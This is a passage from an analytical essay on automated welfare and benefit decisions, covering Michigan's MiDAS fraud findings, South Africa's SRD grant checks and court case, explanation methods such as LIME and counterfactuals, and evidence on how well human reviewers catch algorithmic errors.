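Michigan's unemployment agency let a program called MiDAS find fraud and impose penalties by itself from October 2013 to August 2015. The program also reviewed cases from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeal ruling in a suit against officials and contractors, describes the process as the claimants alleged it. MiDAS looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' reports, and it spread an employer's quarterly wage total evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. It then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer used, and could record fraud if nobody replied within ten days.

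As with Renee, averaging could invent earnings in weeks when a person had none, but the penalty could reach four times the benefit, compared with Centrelink's 10 percent. A woman who had drawn $300 a week for eight weeks could owe a $9,600 penalty on top of the $2,400 she would have to repay. Fraud also requires intent, which a wage total can't show, and Finland reserves judgements of this kind for an official.

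Many people did not understand the accusation. A state audit found that the agency needed to explain more clearly why it accused them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

In August 2017 the state announced the results of its re-examination, which covered people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The last column and the totals are calculated from the agency's counts and percentages.

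| Original finding | Cases re-examined | Fraud findings reversed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The often-quoted figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier, partial check. The agency had by then reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to the Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

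### What the investigators added

If investigators caused the whole difference between 85 and 44 percent, sending them the software-only cases would have prevented about 16,500 wrong findings. Investigators could plausibly have made a difference because they can ask about intent, and in most of the reversed cases the person had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat.

The comparison can't prove this, because nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, and the referred cases may have had stronger evidence of fraud from the start. The agency's categories also changed during the review. In May it had counted a little over 20,000 software-only cases and about 28,000 with some staff involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By August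 the software-only group had almost doubled and the other group had shrunk, so some cases with staff involvement may have ended up in the first row.

Other gaps in the data could make investigators look worse than they were. The table contains only cases that ended in a penalty, so it leaves out flagged claims that investigators looked at and rightly dropped. The re-examination also left out 4,955 cases that people had already taken through appeals, which could have changed either percentage. The agency was also reviewing its own decisions while under pressure to restore public trust. That makes both percentages less certain, though it doesn't obviously explain the gap between them.

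Even so, the second row shows that the agency withdrew more than four in ten of the accusations an investigator had handled. That rate is high enough to reject the idea that an official's involvement makes a finding safe.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In February 2017 it settled a lawsuit over them and said it would keep delaying collection during appeals, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). It announced refunds of more than $20.8 million in August 2017. A second lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, ended with a $20 million settlement in autumn 2022. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency later chose Deloitte for a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

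### The White House memos

The White House's rules for AI in government bind only federal agencies. States ran all three of these programmes, so the rules would not have applied.

The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending and management. Its 2023 draft covered AI used to "control or meaningfully influence" decisions about benefits (Martin, Surani and colleagues, *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, 2024). The final memo, M-24-10 of March 2024, was narrower, applying mainly where the software's output was a "principal basis" for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which keeps that test and calls such systems "high-impact".

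| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Agency tells people when AI leads to an adverse decision about them | No separate duty to tell the individual |
| Human oversight | Trained staff who can intervene and answer for significant decisions | Much the same |
| Appeal | Timely human consideration and a possible remedy, where practicable | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
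| Opting out | A human alternative, where practicable | No such duty |

The loss of notice matters most. Ordinary law still requires the agency to send a letter to a person refused a federal benefit, but the memo no longer requires it to mention the software. In Arkansas, the people affected needed a lawyer to find out that there was an algorithm to challenge.

The "principal basis" test is also open to dispute in cases like those in the second row of Michigan's table, where an agency could argue that it based the finding on the investigator's conclusion, not the software's flag. A memo is only an instruction to agencies, so the next administration can withdraw it, as happened in 2025. The Idaho ruling is harder to undo because it rests on the Constitution.

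### Designing for the challenge

In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) say agencies should consider appeals before choosing any software. They had held a two-day workshop in January 2024 with officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates. Their aim is contestability, the ability to challenge a decision effectively. Where a decision can harm people, designers should choose a technique that those people or their representatives can understand. The agency should test the appeal procedure on real cases before launch, keep records that let it reproduce any decision, and be ready to abandon a system that people can't challenge. It should also treat a high number of challenges as a possible sign of a faulty system.

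An Idaho official who tested an appeal in this way would have found that the hearing officer couldn't change the budget. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a shorter version of the recommendations, says that a computer program's criteria must not displace those in the law. If the law asks whether care is medically necessary, a claimant should be able to rely on a condition that the program ignores, as Ledgerwood would have needed to. Contracts should also stop vendors from using trade secrecy to block appeals, and the federal government should require states that run federal programmes to make decisions contestable. These steps are fairly easy to take at the start and harder afterwards, as the questions about Idaho's manual showed.

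Martin and colleagues, a Stanford group, reply that rules like the White House's treat very different tools alike. They describe a spectrum from software that turns scanned forms into text, through tools that summarise documents, flag suspicious claims or draft decisions, to software that decides alone. Michigan's system belongs at the fully automated end and needs heavy safeguards. But if claimants could opt out of a program that only checks forms for blank boxes, the agency would have to run two systems, and everybody would wait longer.

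Martin and colleagues also point out that the human systems work poorly. States paid 97 percent of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic, but the rate fell below 60 percent when applications surged. In 2022, nearly half of federal food assistance denials were wrong or came without proper notice. They propose giving more scrutiny to tools that act more autonomously, and having staff regularly check a random sample of each tool's results.

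The two groups disagree less than it seems, because Landau and colleagues also exempt back-office tools that don't affect anyone's rights. But autonomy may be the wrong thing to measure. A scanner has almost no autonomy, but if it misreads a payslip of $840 as $8,400, an official may refuse the claim in good faith. Public consultation about the scanner would be a waste of time, but the claimant still needs a letter stating the income the official relied on.

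## South Africa: reviewing refusals when millions apply

South Africans lodge about a million appeals a month over a single grant and lose 99 percent of them, according to figures that a lawyer for two campaign groups gave the Supreme Court of Appeal in August 2026. The lawyer called this "a massive red flag" (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Michigan, by comparison, re-examined about 63,000 fraud findings.

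The Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant pays 370 rand a month, about 23 US dollars, to adults aged 18 to 59 whose monthly income is no more than 624 rand. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the pandemic, and has extended it repeatedly. Bizcommunity's *SRD grant unchanged, other Sassa social grants see hike* puts the cost of the latest extension, to March 2027, at 36.4 billion rand. About 15 million people are on the system and about 8.5 million of them get the grant, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*.

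### Two checks every month

People can apply only online. Twala (2025) describes two automated checks in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court's judgment on the scheme. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) first compares each applicant with government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It then asks the applicant's bank whether more than 624 rand came into the account that month. If the two checks disagree, the bank's result overrides the database result. May (2026) reports in *A peek behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* that commercial banks do the account checks under contract.

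Nomsa, an invented applicant, has no wages. In March her sister sends her 700 rand to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check counts the deposit, and she fails because it exceeds 624 rand.

Such deposits seem to be common. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, surveyed poor adults who had missed the grant in at least one of three months. Those who had failed the bank check described 230 deposits, of which more than half were gifts or donations, 51 were money held for someone else, and only 31 were payment for work. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that without human review the system cannot capture how people with informal livelihoods get by.

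Another kind of error comes from outdated databases, which can still list people as employed or studying after they lose a job or finish a course. SALDRU, a research unit, estimated in 2021 that old records led the agency to refuse 35 percent of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The figure is rough because SALDRU inferred it from the age of the data and how often people change jobs, without checking individual refusals.

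Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) blames the online process for a fall in recipients from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022. The software wasn't the only cause, because the regulations that made the process online-only also cut the income limit from 595 rand to 350. The limit rose to 624 rand after a lawsuit.

### A short reason and an appeal without evidence

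The government's lawyer told the Supreme Court of Appeal that the agency informs applicants directly why it has refused them. The reason it gives is a category, such as "alternative income source identified". In the survey by Howson and colleagues, the agency gave that reason for 71 percent of refusals, although the researchers found sufficient means in only 24 percent of cases. For another 4 percent of refusals, the reason was registration for student aid, but the researchers found nobody who was receiving it. These comparisons rely on people's own reports of their income, and the researchers' institute is one of the groups suing the government.

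Nomsa's refusal doesn't give the date or amount of the deposit that counted against her. The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case to advise the court, argued that a bare online rejection falls below the constitutional minimum and that people need individual reasons they can understand.

Nomsa has 90 days to appeal online. She picks a reason from a list and waits up to 90 more days for a text message, according to The Citizen's *SRD grant Sassa turns down 10 million appeals*. The regulations bar her from submitting any evidence that she left out of her application, but the application form gave her nowhere to upload a pharmacy receipt. An independent tribunal formally decides the appeal, but Howson and colleagues say that in practice an appeal only repeats the same bank and database checks, much like the repeat assessments in Australian aged care.

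The government's lawyer replied that people can have a wrong record corrected, and the tribunal then checks the database again. That could help someone the unemployment insurance fund still lists by mistake, if the fund updates its records in time, but it can't help Nomsa, because her bank record is accurate.

### The High Court's ruling

On 23 January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala held that much of the system was unconstitutional. The order would:

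- let people apply at the agency's offices as well as online;
- count only regular earnings as income, and only regular money that a person has a legal right to as financial support;
- strike down the clauses that authorise the database and bank checks;
- let people submit new evidence when they appeal.

The last change required deleting the word "not" from one regulation. The government had already conceded that appeals were too narrow and should be complete rehearings. The judge also ordered plans to raise the grant and the income limit, and to pay approved people on time.

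Twala agreed that a scheme spending public money needs safeguards against fraud, and he allowed the application form to keep asking about gifts and donations. He objected to both checks, rather than to automation itself, because they excluded eligible people and the government knew this but kept using them to hold down spending. The government's own estimate was that 18.3 million people qualified, but it had budgeted for 10.5 million.

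The remedy is harder to defend than the finding. Without the two checks, the regulations leave the agency with only an applicant's declaration and a questionnaire, and the Treasury reasonably argues that this would let in people who don't qualify. The campaign groups had offered the judge a milder alternative, in which the agency would ignore the bank results until it had fixed four listed faults, such as counting the same money twice within a household. That would have kept a useful source of evidence, since a deposit of 700 rand gives the agency good reason to ask Nomsa about it, though little reason to refuse her.

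### Cost and speed on appeal

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends the lower court's order, so the old rules can continue in the meantime.

The Treasury's main argument was cost. GroundUp reports that the Treasury estimated the relief sought would cost between 93 and 139 billion rand a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose. The campaign groups answered that they wanted small increases closer to inflation, and that the last increase, of 20 rand a month, had cost about 2 billion rand.

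The Treasury's estimate is mostly the cost of paying more people a larger grant, and hardly any of it is the cost of explaining or reviewing decisions. The relevant figure for the bank check is the Treasury's claim about the cost of ignoring gifts and loans. The High Court judgment records that figure inconsistently, as an increase *by* up to 60 billion rand in one place and *to* 60 billion in another. In the *Mathews* calculation, a safeguard's cost includes officials' time. If it also included every grant paid to someone who was entitled to it, a programme could justify any error that saved money. The campaign groups' lawyer said that a government that can't afford so many recipients should change the eligibility criteria openly.

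The government also argued that the checks prevent fraud, and they probably prevent some. But applying online also creates risks. Two Stellenbosch University students discovered large numbers of fraudulent applications in the names of people who had just turned 18, according to GroundUp's *SASSA expects to save R341-million by tightening screenings*.

The agency's argument about speed was stronger. Its lawyer said that requiring human intervention for 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". At ten minutes per case, the work would take 2.5 million hours a month, or about 19,000 officials working 130 hours each. But the High Court's order doesn't require this, since people who can use the online system could keep doing so. Officials would mainly handle in-person applications and appeals.

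### What review on request can correct

Suppose software makes *N* decisions, and a share *e* of them are wrongful refusals. If people contest a share *a* of those refusals and review corrects a share *r* of the contested ones, it corrects *N* × *e* × *a* × *r* errors. With a million decisions, 5 percent of them wrongful refusals, 10 percent of those contested and 80 percent of the contested ones corrected, review corrects 4,000 of 50,000 errors.

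The share of wrongful refusals corrected is *a* × *r*, here 8 percent, whatever the error rate. Perfect reviewers would raise it only to 10 percent, because 45,000 of the people wrongly refused never ask for a review. If half of them asked, the same imperfect reviewers would correct 20,000 errors. A clear refusal letter that prompts more people to ask can therefore lead to more corrections than better reviewers would.

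Some people also contest correct decisions. If 2 percent of the other 950,000 do so, reviewers get 19,000 unfounded appeals on top of the 5,000 well-founded ones. At an hour each, the appeals take 24,000 hours. The agency could instead spend those hours on uncontested refusals, chosen either at random or by how much harm they would do if wrong. The table assumes that reviewers are equally accurate in every case, that serious refusals are wrong as often as others, and that one serious error does ten times the harm of an ordinary one.

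| Use of 24,000 hours | Errors corrected | Hours per correction | Harm prevented (ordinary error = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested refusals | 4,000 | 6 | 4,000 |
| Uncontested refusals chosen at random | 885 | 27 | 885 |
| Uncontested refusals with the most at stake | 885 | 27 | 8,850 |

Hearing appeals prevents far more harm than checking refusals at random, because people who appeal often have information that the software lacks. Checking the most serious refusals prevents more harm than hearing appeals if a serious error does at least about four and a half times as much damage as an ordinary one. The gap between wrongly refusing a home-care package and wrongly refusing a parking permit is surely larger than that. The SRD grant pays everyone the same amount, so the agency would have to judge how serious a refusal is from the applicant's circumstances, such as whether they have any other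 income.

Random checks can also reveal faults that affect many cases, a benefit the table doesn't show. Checking a sample of 2,400 refusals would take a tenth of the hours and reveal about 90 errors. If 35 of them had the same cause, the agency could correct the software and reopen perhaps 18,000 other cases. Appeals can expose a common fault too, but only if the agency looks for patterns, as Centrelink failed to do with Robodebt.

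Relying on appeals also favours people who find appealing easy. In South Africa, Howson and colleagues found that appeals were less likely from men, people with poor internet access, people without tertiary education, and people who had not applied on their own phone. One interviewee never appealed because others had said it changed nothing.

The survey results support that person's view. Some 84 percent of the applicants surveyed had appealed at least once, but only 5.3 percent had ever won. These aren't national rates, because the survey deliberately recruited people who had missed payments. By the lawyers' round figures, about 10,000 of a million monthly appeals succeed. If just a million of each month's refusals were wrong, appeals would correct 1 percent of the errors, far below the 8 percent in the example.

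### Why reversal rates are not error rates

The table compares the South African results with recent figures from programmes where officials make most or all first decisions, and from New Zealand, whose totals don't separate automated decisions from others.

| Programme | First decision | Appeals or reviews | Result changed for the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, SRD grant, one financial year, reported in 2024 | Software | About 10 million | About 1% |
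| UK, social security appeals, January–March 2026 | Mostly officials | 28,000 closed, 59% of them at a hearing | 60% of those heard |
| New Zealand, benefit reviews, 2024/25 | Not separated | 1,716 | 17%, fully or partly |
| Scotland, crisis grants, 2025/26 | Council officials | 549 handled | 21% of those decided |
| Scotland, community care grants, 2025/26 | Council officials | 193 handled | 56% of those decided |

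The South African row comes from The Citizen, which gives the success rate as about 2 percent, although its count of 112,000 successful appeals works out to nearer 1 percent. The British figures are from Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds*, the New Zealand ones from the Ministry of Social Development's *The Ministry's internal appeals process* (2025), and the Scottish ones from the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman's *Statistics 2025-26* (2026).

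The share of contested decisions that reviewers change depends partly on who appeals, so Britain's 60 percent rate does not mean that officials there make mistakes in 60 percent of cases. In the worked example, reviewers change 4,000 of 24,000 contested decisions, or 17 percent, which is similar to New Zealand's rate. Suppose that appealing then becomes harder, and all but 1,000 of the people with unfounded appeals decide not to appeal. Reviewers now change 4,000 of 6,000 decisions, or 67 percent, which is similar to Britain's rate. The software is still wrong 5 percent of the time, and only the group of people appealing has changed.

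Real appellants select themselves in several ways. Most of the British appeals concern personal independence payment, a disability benefit that depends on a health assessment. Research cited by the Scottish Commission on Social Security suggests that whether people appeal can depend on how confident they are that their application reflected their lives. Claimants must usually go through an internal review before reaching the tribunal, which removes some cases. They can also bring new evidence to a hearing, as American disability claimants could in *Mathews*.

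The low success rate of appeals in South Africa doesn't show whether the refusals were correct, because an appeal decided on the same records will normally agree with the first decision, whether those records are right or wrong. A social development official told The Citizen that better data checks had excluded many appellants, which treats the low rate as a sign that the checks work. The campaign groups treat it as a sign that the system is broken. Officials could settle the question by phoning a random sample of refused applicants and checking their bank statements, which would take a few thousand hours.

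### The harm done by slow decisions

The best argument for automation is that when decisions are slow, even people who are eventually approved go without support while they wait. Twala accepted that the government had acted swiftly in 2020, and more than 16 million people benefited in the early stages. He also cited an earlier case in which the same agency had failed to process a care grant application for two years, leaving the applicant without the grant just as a wrongful refusal would have.

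Suppose 1,000 eligible people apply for a monthly grant. Software decides at once and wrongly refuses 50 of them for the whole year, so they miss 600 monthly payments. Careful officials wrongly refuse only 20 people, but take three months over every application. Those 20 miss 240 payments and the other 980 miss 2,940 while they wait, a total of 3,180. The officials' system is more accurate but causes more than five times as many missed payments. Officials could pay the arrears later, but applicants would still be without the grant for food while they waited.

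This argument depends on the error rate. If the software wrongly refused 350 of the 1,000, as the 2021 estimate for South Africa implies, people would miss 4,200 payments, more than under the slow officials. The two systems cause the same number of missed payments when the software wrongly refuses about 27 percent of eligible people. The government's case for speed would be very strong if the software were wrong 5 percent of the time, but nobody has shown that the SRD checks are that accurate.

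A fast decision also helps applicants only if the department then pays them. The department left 3.1 billion rand of SRD money unspent in 2025/26 and still has to pay it to beneficiaries, according to GroundUp's *R4.8-billion meant for social grants goes unspent*. That amount would cover more than eight million monthly payments.

Human review can also be slow. Rizzotti and Tomlinson (2026) found in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* that British social security appeals took 35 weeks on average in early 2026, up from 18 at the start of 2013. Such delays discourage some people from appealing at all. Tribunals now close roughly half as many cases per sitting day as in the early 2010s, possibly because cases have become more complex. But Rizzotti and Tomlinson estimate that about 13 percent more capacity, a fairly modest increase, would have stopped the social security backlog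 from growing since 2021–22.

South Africa would need far more reviewers, about 2,600 if an official spent 20 minutes on each of a million monthly appeals. If each reviewer cost 30,000 rand a month, an invented figure, the total would be roughly 920 million rand a year, or 2.5 percent of the grant's budget. Each review would cost 77 rand, about a fifth of one month's grant. On money alone, the reviews would be worth their cost if just over a fifth of them corrected a wrongful refusal. More people would appeal once appeals began to succeed, so the bill could be higher.

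Much of this work would be unnecessary if the agency asked about a deposit before refusing. A text message could tell Nomsa that 700 rand had arrived in her account on 12 March and ask what it was for. The software could accept a plausible answer about a single deposit and pay her. It could also send a random sample of applicants' answers to officials, who would ask for proof. Some people would lie, and the agency could use the sample to estimate how many.

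## Whether explanations and human reviewers catch errors

A text message about the deposit would help Nomsa because it includes the figure that counted against her. Many explanations that software can produce omit such figures, so a claimant can read one carefully and still miss a simple mistake.

### Four explanations of one mistake

In a hypothetical case, Pavel, a hospital porter with one child, earns 1,070 euros a month and applies for help with his rent. Someone transposes two digits in the payroll records, so the benefit office's software reads his income as 1,700 euros. The income limit for a parent of one child is 1,500 euros, so the software rejects his application.

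If the office uses fixed rules, the program can print a trace of the rules it applied and the figures it compared. Suppose instead that the office uses a learned model that produces a simple score, and pays anyone with at least 50 points:

score = 100 − 0.04 × monthly income + 10 × number of children

Pavel gets 100 − 68 + 10 = 42 points. With his real income, he would get 67. This model is interpretable, meaning people can read its weights and redo the sum. Many learned models are too complicated for that, so developers describe their results in other ways. A feature attribution shows how much each input raised or lowered a score. A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result.

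| Explanation | What Pavel's letter would contain | Would he spot the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | Income 1,700, limit 1,500, refused | Yes, immediately |
| Model weights | The formula and the pass mark | Only if he redoes the sum with his own income |
| Feature attribution | Income −20, children +4, compared with an average applicant | Probably not |
| Counterfactual | "With 200 less in income you would have qualified" | Probably not, and it could mislead him |

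The attribution assumes that an average applicant earns 1,200 euros and has 0.6 children. Pavel would have to know this to realise that his real income of 1,070 euros should have gained him points. The counterfactual is worse, because he may subtract 200 euros from his real income and conclude that the limit is 870 euros. If the letter said that he would have qualified with an income of 1,500 euros or less, he would see the mistake at once.

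Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. A counterfactual about that ratio would alert her to the error, but many other counterfactuals are equally true (Pavel, for example, would also have qualified with a second child), and she might not get the useful one. They conclude that the bank should simply ask her to confirm the data it holds. A public body could do the same by printing the inputs on every refusal, whatever other explanation it gives.

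### An error somewhere nearby

Printing the inputs doesn't help if the data are right but the model's output is still wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanation methods cannot show whether this has happened. One method they examine, LIME, repeatedly varies the inputs around a person's case and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs.

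In one example, LIME explains a loan refusal with a formula that describes the model's behaviour across a neighbourhood of similar cases. According to the formula, asking for more money would have raised the applicant's chance of approval. Even if she is right to find this absurd, it shows only that the model's estimate is wrong for some case in that neighbourhood. That case could be somebody borrowing 500 euros more, and her own refusal could still be correct.

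Freiesleben and colleagues prove comparable results for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that looks for a set of facts that almost always determines the result. Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, so finding an error in a similar case is weak evidence about the disputed one. People's intuitions can also be wrong. For example, a bank may reasonably lend to an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, because the law treats their contracts differently.

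Freiesleben and colleagues think other evidence should overturn a decision. A wrong input like Pavel's is enough if correcting it changes the result. He could check that if the office let him try different values in the model. A decision should also be overturned if the model left out important information, such as the handwritten notes and early drafts of a student whom software has flagged for cheating.

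They also want people to know when equally good models disagree about them. Developers make arbitrary choices during training, such as which random numbers to start with, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but treat individuals differently. Suppose a council trains 100 such models to assess Owen's claim, and 70 refuse it while 30 accept it. Whatever the right answer is, at least 30 of the models are wrong about him. That figure describes a model picked at random, before anyone knows what it decided, so it isn't the chance that his refusal is wrong. But the disagreement is a good reason to have an official decide the claim.

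This evidence costs money. The council would have to train several models, respond to people's additional evidence and perhaps reveal commercial secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that an organisation that can't support people who contest its decisions perhaps shouldn't automate those decisions.

Huang and Grote's definition of contestability offers an answer to the argument against common explanations. They distinguish between evidence strong enough to overturn a decision and evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and require only the latter. A strange LIME result could meet that standard. This suits public bodies, since people in Britain, Germany and Finland can ask for a review without any evidence. It is enough for an explanation to help Pavel tell the official where to look, even if it doesn't prove that he is right.

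Counterfactuals can also be strong evidence about an individual if they change something the office must not consider. If a model would have accepted a woman had she been white, with everything else unchanged, she has grounds to complain even if the model treats most people well. But someone has to think of testing this, and changing one characteristic at a time may not be enough. A model might refuse her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were both. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to test. An office that chooses which counterfactual to send can also avoid the embarrassing ones.

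Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people test several changes they choose themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the model. The office would have to limit the number of tests, because the answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. Case workers would also cost far more than letters, and Huang and Grote do not specify how much cost is acceptable.

### Explanations that only sound right

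An explanation is useful in a dispute only if it describes what the software did. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that people who challenge a LIME or SHAP explanation (SHAP is another attribution method) are challenging an approximation built by a different system. Small changes in the inputs can also alter the explanation, so two claimants with almost identical cases may get different reasons. The paper considers this worse than giving no explanation. That seems too strong if an official will then check the file, but fair if the claimant gets only the letter.

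*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) distinguishes explanations that are faithful to a system's behaviour from ones that are merely plausible. Language models make it easy to produce plausible ones. Brazil's INACIA system, for example, has a language model judge whether a case has a basis in law and then give its reasons. Those reasons may be legally sound, and a lawyer can check them against the file, but they don't prove that the model used them to reach its result.

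### Fairness ratings

Most people who receive a refusal can't tell whether the explanation accurately reflects how the decision was made, but they do form an opinion about whether the office treated them fairly. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), a study from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, measured opinions about fairness among 4,250 people chosen to resemble the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant read about decisions on an Afghan asylum seeker's request to move nearer to his sister, a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate's application for a master's course.

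The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five kinds of explanation. One group read only the result, another also read that the office had followed "the applicable regulations", and a third read the result and the general criteria. The last two groups read the criteria plus an individual explanation, either the cause (no daycare place was free at the centres the mother chose) or a counterfactual (she might have got a place further away). Half of the participants saw an official's signature, and the other half were told the decision was fully automated. Participants then rated the decision's fairness from 1 to 7.

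Without an explanation, people rated human decisions 0.58 points fairer than automated ones. Individual explanations made both seem fairer, but they raised the ratings of automated decisions more. The gap shrank to 0.17 points when the explanation gave a cause and 0.21 when it gave a counterfactual. In the asylum and university cases, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In the daycare case, a gap of 0.26 to 0.36 points remained.

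These results are a good reason to give individual explanations, because people are more likely to cooperate with an authority they consider fair. They don't show that explanations make decisions more accurate or help people contest them. The phrase about applicable regulations gave people no information, but it raised the ratings of automated decisions by 0.30 points and of human ones by 0.39. For human university decisions, it raised ratings as much as an individual explanation did. An office could therefore improve its ratings by adding such a phrase, without correcting any mistakes.

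To measure whether explanations help people contest decisions, researchers could send participants refusal letters with planted errors like Pavel's and count how many people find the errors, ask for a review and win. Henning and Langenbach didn't ask participants to look for mistakes. Experiments that measure accuracy mostly test the people who use the software rather than the people who are refused.

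### Ben Green's critique of human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised officials' discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green objects that almost all of these policies assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, although most research suggests people can't do so reliably.

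Some of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much. Police in London, for example, believed a live facial recognition system's matches three times as often as they should have. Other officials accept advice selectively. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher to Black defendants than to white ones with the same risk score, so the power to override the software let judges add their own bias to the decisions.

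Explaining the software to officials doesn't seem to solve the problem. Green cites experiments in which explanations failed to help people use predictions better, and others in which they made people trust wrong recommendations more. They increased this trust even when they had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. An official reading Pavel's rule trace would probably find it convincing, since 1,700 is more than 1,500, but Pavel knows what he earns and would spot the mistake.

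Green also argues that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, though the chief had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but their superiors had chosen to give them software with that error rate.

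Human reviewers do sometimes catch errors. Green mentions a study of a tool that scores reports of possible child neglect or abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. It also summarises earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on software, and that people show less automation bias when they are accountable to others for their decisions.

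### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people with benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance and was asked not to look anything up. Thirty-one worked alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong, and the number ranged from none to 21 of the 45.

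Caseworkers answered 49 percent of the questions correctly on their own and 76 percent with the best chatbots. Gosciak and colleagues measured the effect of a single wrong suggestion by comparing answers to 35 questions for which some participants had seen one. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows how often a chatbot has to be right for caseworkers to do better with it than without it.

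| Question | Right answers, no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Even a poor chatbot helps caseworkers on hard questions, because they seldom know the answer. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion leads many people to miss an answer they would otherwise have got right. A real chatbot built for these caseworkers scored 85 percent on multiple-choice questions and 76 percent on a sample of open ones, so it might help or harm them on easy questions. The estimate for easy questions is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

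The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (correlation 0.04), and they reported following about 70 percent of its suggestions. During the study they couldn't consult a policy manual, which caseworkers can do on the job if they have time. They also advise applicants and don't decide claims, though an official who does decide them would do more damage by wrongly trusting a chatbot.

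People may reject correct advice at least as often as they follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

### When overrides add errors

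Reviewers can miss wrong decisions and override correct ones, and both failings matter when software is usually right. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. An official reviews all of them and corrects 30 of the 50. If the same official also overrides 5 percent of the 950 correct decisions, that adds about 48 new errors, so the total rises from 50 without review to about 68 with it.

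In general, let *e* be the share of decisions that the software gets wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the official overrides, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the official overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If 5 percent of decisions are wrong, human review reduces errors only when the official is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one. If 30 percent are wrong, just over twice as likely is enough. In Michigan, the state later reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings that software had made alone, so even an official who overrode findings at random would have improved the results.

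The formula treats all errors alike, which is wrong when some do much more harm than others. If an official reviews only refusals, the one new mistake they can make is to pay someone who doesn't qualify. If a wrongful refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrongful payment, an official who is twice as likely to override a wrongful refusal as a correct one does more good than harm, even if only 5 percent of refusals are wrongful.

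An agency therefore can't prove that its oversight works by reporting how often officials override the software. In the example, the official overrides nearly 8 percent of decisions and makes things worse, whereas one who corrected the same 30 errors and changed nothing else would override only 3 percent. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar point and recommends checking individual cases as well as correction rates, along with how long officials spend on reviews, what reasons they give, and whether a different person re-examines a contested case.

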